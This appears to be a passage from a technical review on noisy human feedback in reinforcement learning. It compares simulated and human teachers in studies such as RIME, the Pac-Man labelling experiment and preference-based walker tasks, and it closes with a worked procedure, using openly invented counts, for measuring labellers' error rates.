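In the table below, "similar movements" means errors occur on pairs of movements that are nearly alike. "Different effort" means errors depend on how much the two movements differ in joint force or, in the button task, in how far the robot's hand moves. "Network unsure" means errors occur on pairs the network gives almost equal rewards. The figures are total rewards averaged over five runs.

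| Where the errors fall | Running robot, 10% errors | Running robot, 40% errors | Walking robot, 40% errors | Button task, 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 652 | 309 | 120 | 1,238 |
| Similar movements | 585 | 270 | 360 | 548 |
| Different effort | 642 | 114 | 271 | 2,907 |
| Network unsure | 550 | 2 | 113 | 68 |
| Similar movements and network unsure | 562 | 0.04 | 170 | 362 |

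RIME performs worst when errors fall where the network's predictions are close to 50/50, because those errors hardly contradict the predictions. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.52, a wrong label has a loss of 0.73, barely more than the 0.65 for a correct one.

RIME's filter seems to cause much of the damage. On the running robot, with the last two kinds of error at 40 percent, RIME scored 2 and 0.04, while PEBBLE, which has no filter, scored 188 and 280.

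Not every pattern is harder than random flips. Li and colleagues tested eight patterns at four error rates on three walking and running robots, and RIME scored lower with the pattern than with random flips in 65 of the 96 cases. Scores also varied widely between runs. For the walking robot at 40 percent errors, the average scores of 360 and 120 had standard deviations of 166 and 104, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

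Knowing the pattern of errors helps with training. In one test, the errors fell on pairs of similar movements, and Li and colleagues trained only on the pairs least likely to be wrong. When they also knew the error rate, this consistently beat RIME. They leave measuring how often people make these errors to future user studies. Until then, the choice of error pattern in a test can favour one method over another, as it did with CleanRM's generated errors.

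### Twenty-six people and one program

Griffith and colleagues had tested Advise only with simulated teachers. Cederborg and colleagues compared human teachers with a program on the same material. They recorded themselves playing Pac-Man until they won or lost, and 26 volunteers from their campus labelled the moves. Each volunteer first played the game for five minutes and practised labelling on one video, then labelled a five-minute video of each of two other boards.

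To build the simulated teacher, the researchers trained an agent until it learned one policy that always won. The teacher labelled a move good if it matched the policy's choice and bad otherwise. It gave no feedback on moves the agent had never tried during training.

A new agent then learned each board from reward, with one teacher's labels guiding its moves. The agent judged each action separately and assumed C = 0.7 for every teacher, including the program. Every agent eventually learned to play well, so the researchers measured the average score over the first 1,000 games, which is higher when the agent learns faster.

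| Teacher | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The program's labels added 18 points on each board, while the volunteers' labels added 36 on one and 59 on the other. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the program to do better, but found that it had labeled moves bad when they belonged to other ways of winning. If Pac-Man can safely eat either of two pellets first, the volunteers could label both orders good, but the program labels one of them bad, so the agent tries a perfectly good route less often.

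The program was still useful because some situations have only one sensible move, such as escaping from the ghost, and it labelled those correctly.

The result doesn't show that people are better than a perfect teacher. Cederborg and colleagues didn't test a program that accepted every winning move, and such a program might have beaten the volunteers. The conditions also suited people, since Pac-Man paused after each move. The published margins of error are small, about 1 and 4 points for the volunteers without instructions about silence. But they are based on 780 training runs, 30 for each volunteer, so they give little indication of how much another group of 26 people might differ.

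### Instructions about silence

The volunteers had stayed silent after about 30 percent of moves. To find out whether instructions could change what the volunteers meant by silence, Cederborg and colleagues then split them into two groups of 13, balanced for playing skill and for how much feedback and praise they gave. They told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean he had made no mistake, and the other that he would take it to mean he could have done better. Both groups labelled the same two videos again, mirrored left to right so that they looked new.

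The first instruction lowered the scores to 447 and 371, while the second hardly changed them. The first group was told to press "correct" only when sure that a move was the best one, which is a more likely reason for the difference than tiredness, because both groups were labelling for the second time. If the agent ignored silence, as it apparently did for these scores, it lost much of the first group's approval of moves that were merely good.

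The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Treating silence as "good" improved learning on both boards, even with labels from people who had been told that silence meant "bad".

This may be due more to the videos than to the volunteers. When Cederborg and colleagues replaced all the labels with "good", the agent learned significantly better than when they replaced them all with "bad". The recorded moves were better than random ones, so an agent benefits from repeating them whatever the teacher meant. The same interpretation would have reinforced mistakes with the reward-focused dog trainers in Loftin and colleagues' study.

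### Other comparisons with people

Later studies have mostly used comparisons between two movements, and human teachers don't always do better than simulated ones. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had 50 people judge each pair of movements by a simulated walker and used the majority's answer. Their simulated teacher always preferred the movement with more reward. The table shows the trained walker's reward as a share of what it earned when it learned from the true reward.

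| Task | People, first 190,000 steps | Program, first 190,000 steps | People, remaining 310,000 steps | Program, remaining 310,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

After the first round of labels, when people and the program had judged the same pairs, people were ahead on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find the comparisons harder once the walker's movements are close to the target. A simulated teacher with a constant error rate can't reproduce this change in difficulty. A single person would also probably do worse than the majority vote of 50 people.

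The hidden reward isn't always the best standard for judging people's feedback. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) found that, on most simulated robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient. Human labels worked better than simulated ones on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot. However, each human result came from a single run.

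*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the reward in 60 and 55 percent of cases in two datasets of a robot hand handling a pen. It treats this as noise, but independent mistakes alone can't explain the 60 percent, because even someone answering at random would contradict the reward only about half the time. The labellers may have preferred something that the reward doesn't measure. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* also often gave different ratings to movements with similar rewards.

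Such differences can affect which method looks best. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that, on some easy tasks, older methods did better with simulated teachers than with people, and warned that tests with simulated teachers can mislead.

### Checking the labels in a new project

Anyone collecting labels can measure their own teachers before choosing an error model:

1. Mix in some actions whose right label is already known. These should include near misses as well as obvious cases, and the answer key has to accept every good solution.
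2. Show some actions twice in the same session, with other actions in between. Mirroring them, as in the Pac-Man study, makes them harder to recognise.
3. Calculate the false-bad rate α from the known good actions and the false-good rate β from the known bad ones. Count silences separately for each group.
4. Repeat the calculation for each teacher, and for the early and late parts of the work.
5. Test the learner with simulated teachers at the measured rates and at higher ones.

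The counts below are invented. In each half of a project, two teachers each label 100 actions known to be good and 100 known to be bad, without skipping any.

| Invented data | Good actions labelled bad | Bad actions labelled good | α | β | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A, first half | 6 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Teacher A, second half | 4 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
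| Teacher B, first half | 16 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Teacher B, second half | 14 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Both teachers, whole project | 40 of 400 | 90 of 400 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The main problem is that A has become much more lenient, which the overall error of 0.16 does not show. With a single symmetric error rate, every "good" label would multiply the odds that an action is good by about 5. That is about right for B, but A's praise in the second half should multiply them by only 0.96/0.40 = 2.4. A's criticism is stronger evidence than B's, since it divides the odds by 0.60/0.04 = 15, compared with 6 for B.

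Suppose each teacher also labels 100 actions twice, half of them good and half bad, spread evenly over the project. If all mistakes were independent and occurred at the rates in the table, each teacher would repeat their own label for about 75 of the actions. B does so for 76, close to the expected number, but A does so for 92, so A tends to repeat the same mistakes. Asking B again would help correct B's errors, but correcting A's would take a second teacher or clearer instructions.

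For the simulated test, A's rates in the second half are a sensible starting point. Each rate was measured on only 100 actions, so the true α could be as high as 0.10 and the true β as high as 0.50. The test should therefore include a teacher with those higher rates too. Rates above the measured values are also worth testing because actions with a known answer are often easier to judge than the rest, and because people may make more mistakes as the agent gets closer to the target. At least one simulated teacher should repeat its mistakes on the same actions, as A does, instead of making new ones at random.

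The final test needs teachers whose labels the researcher hasn't used to choose any settings. After they train the agent, the researcher measures how well it does the task, because an agent that accurately predicts its teachers' labels may only have learned their mistakes.
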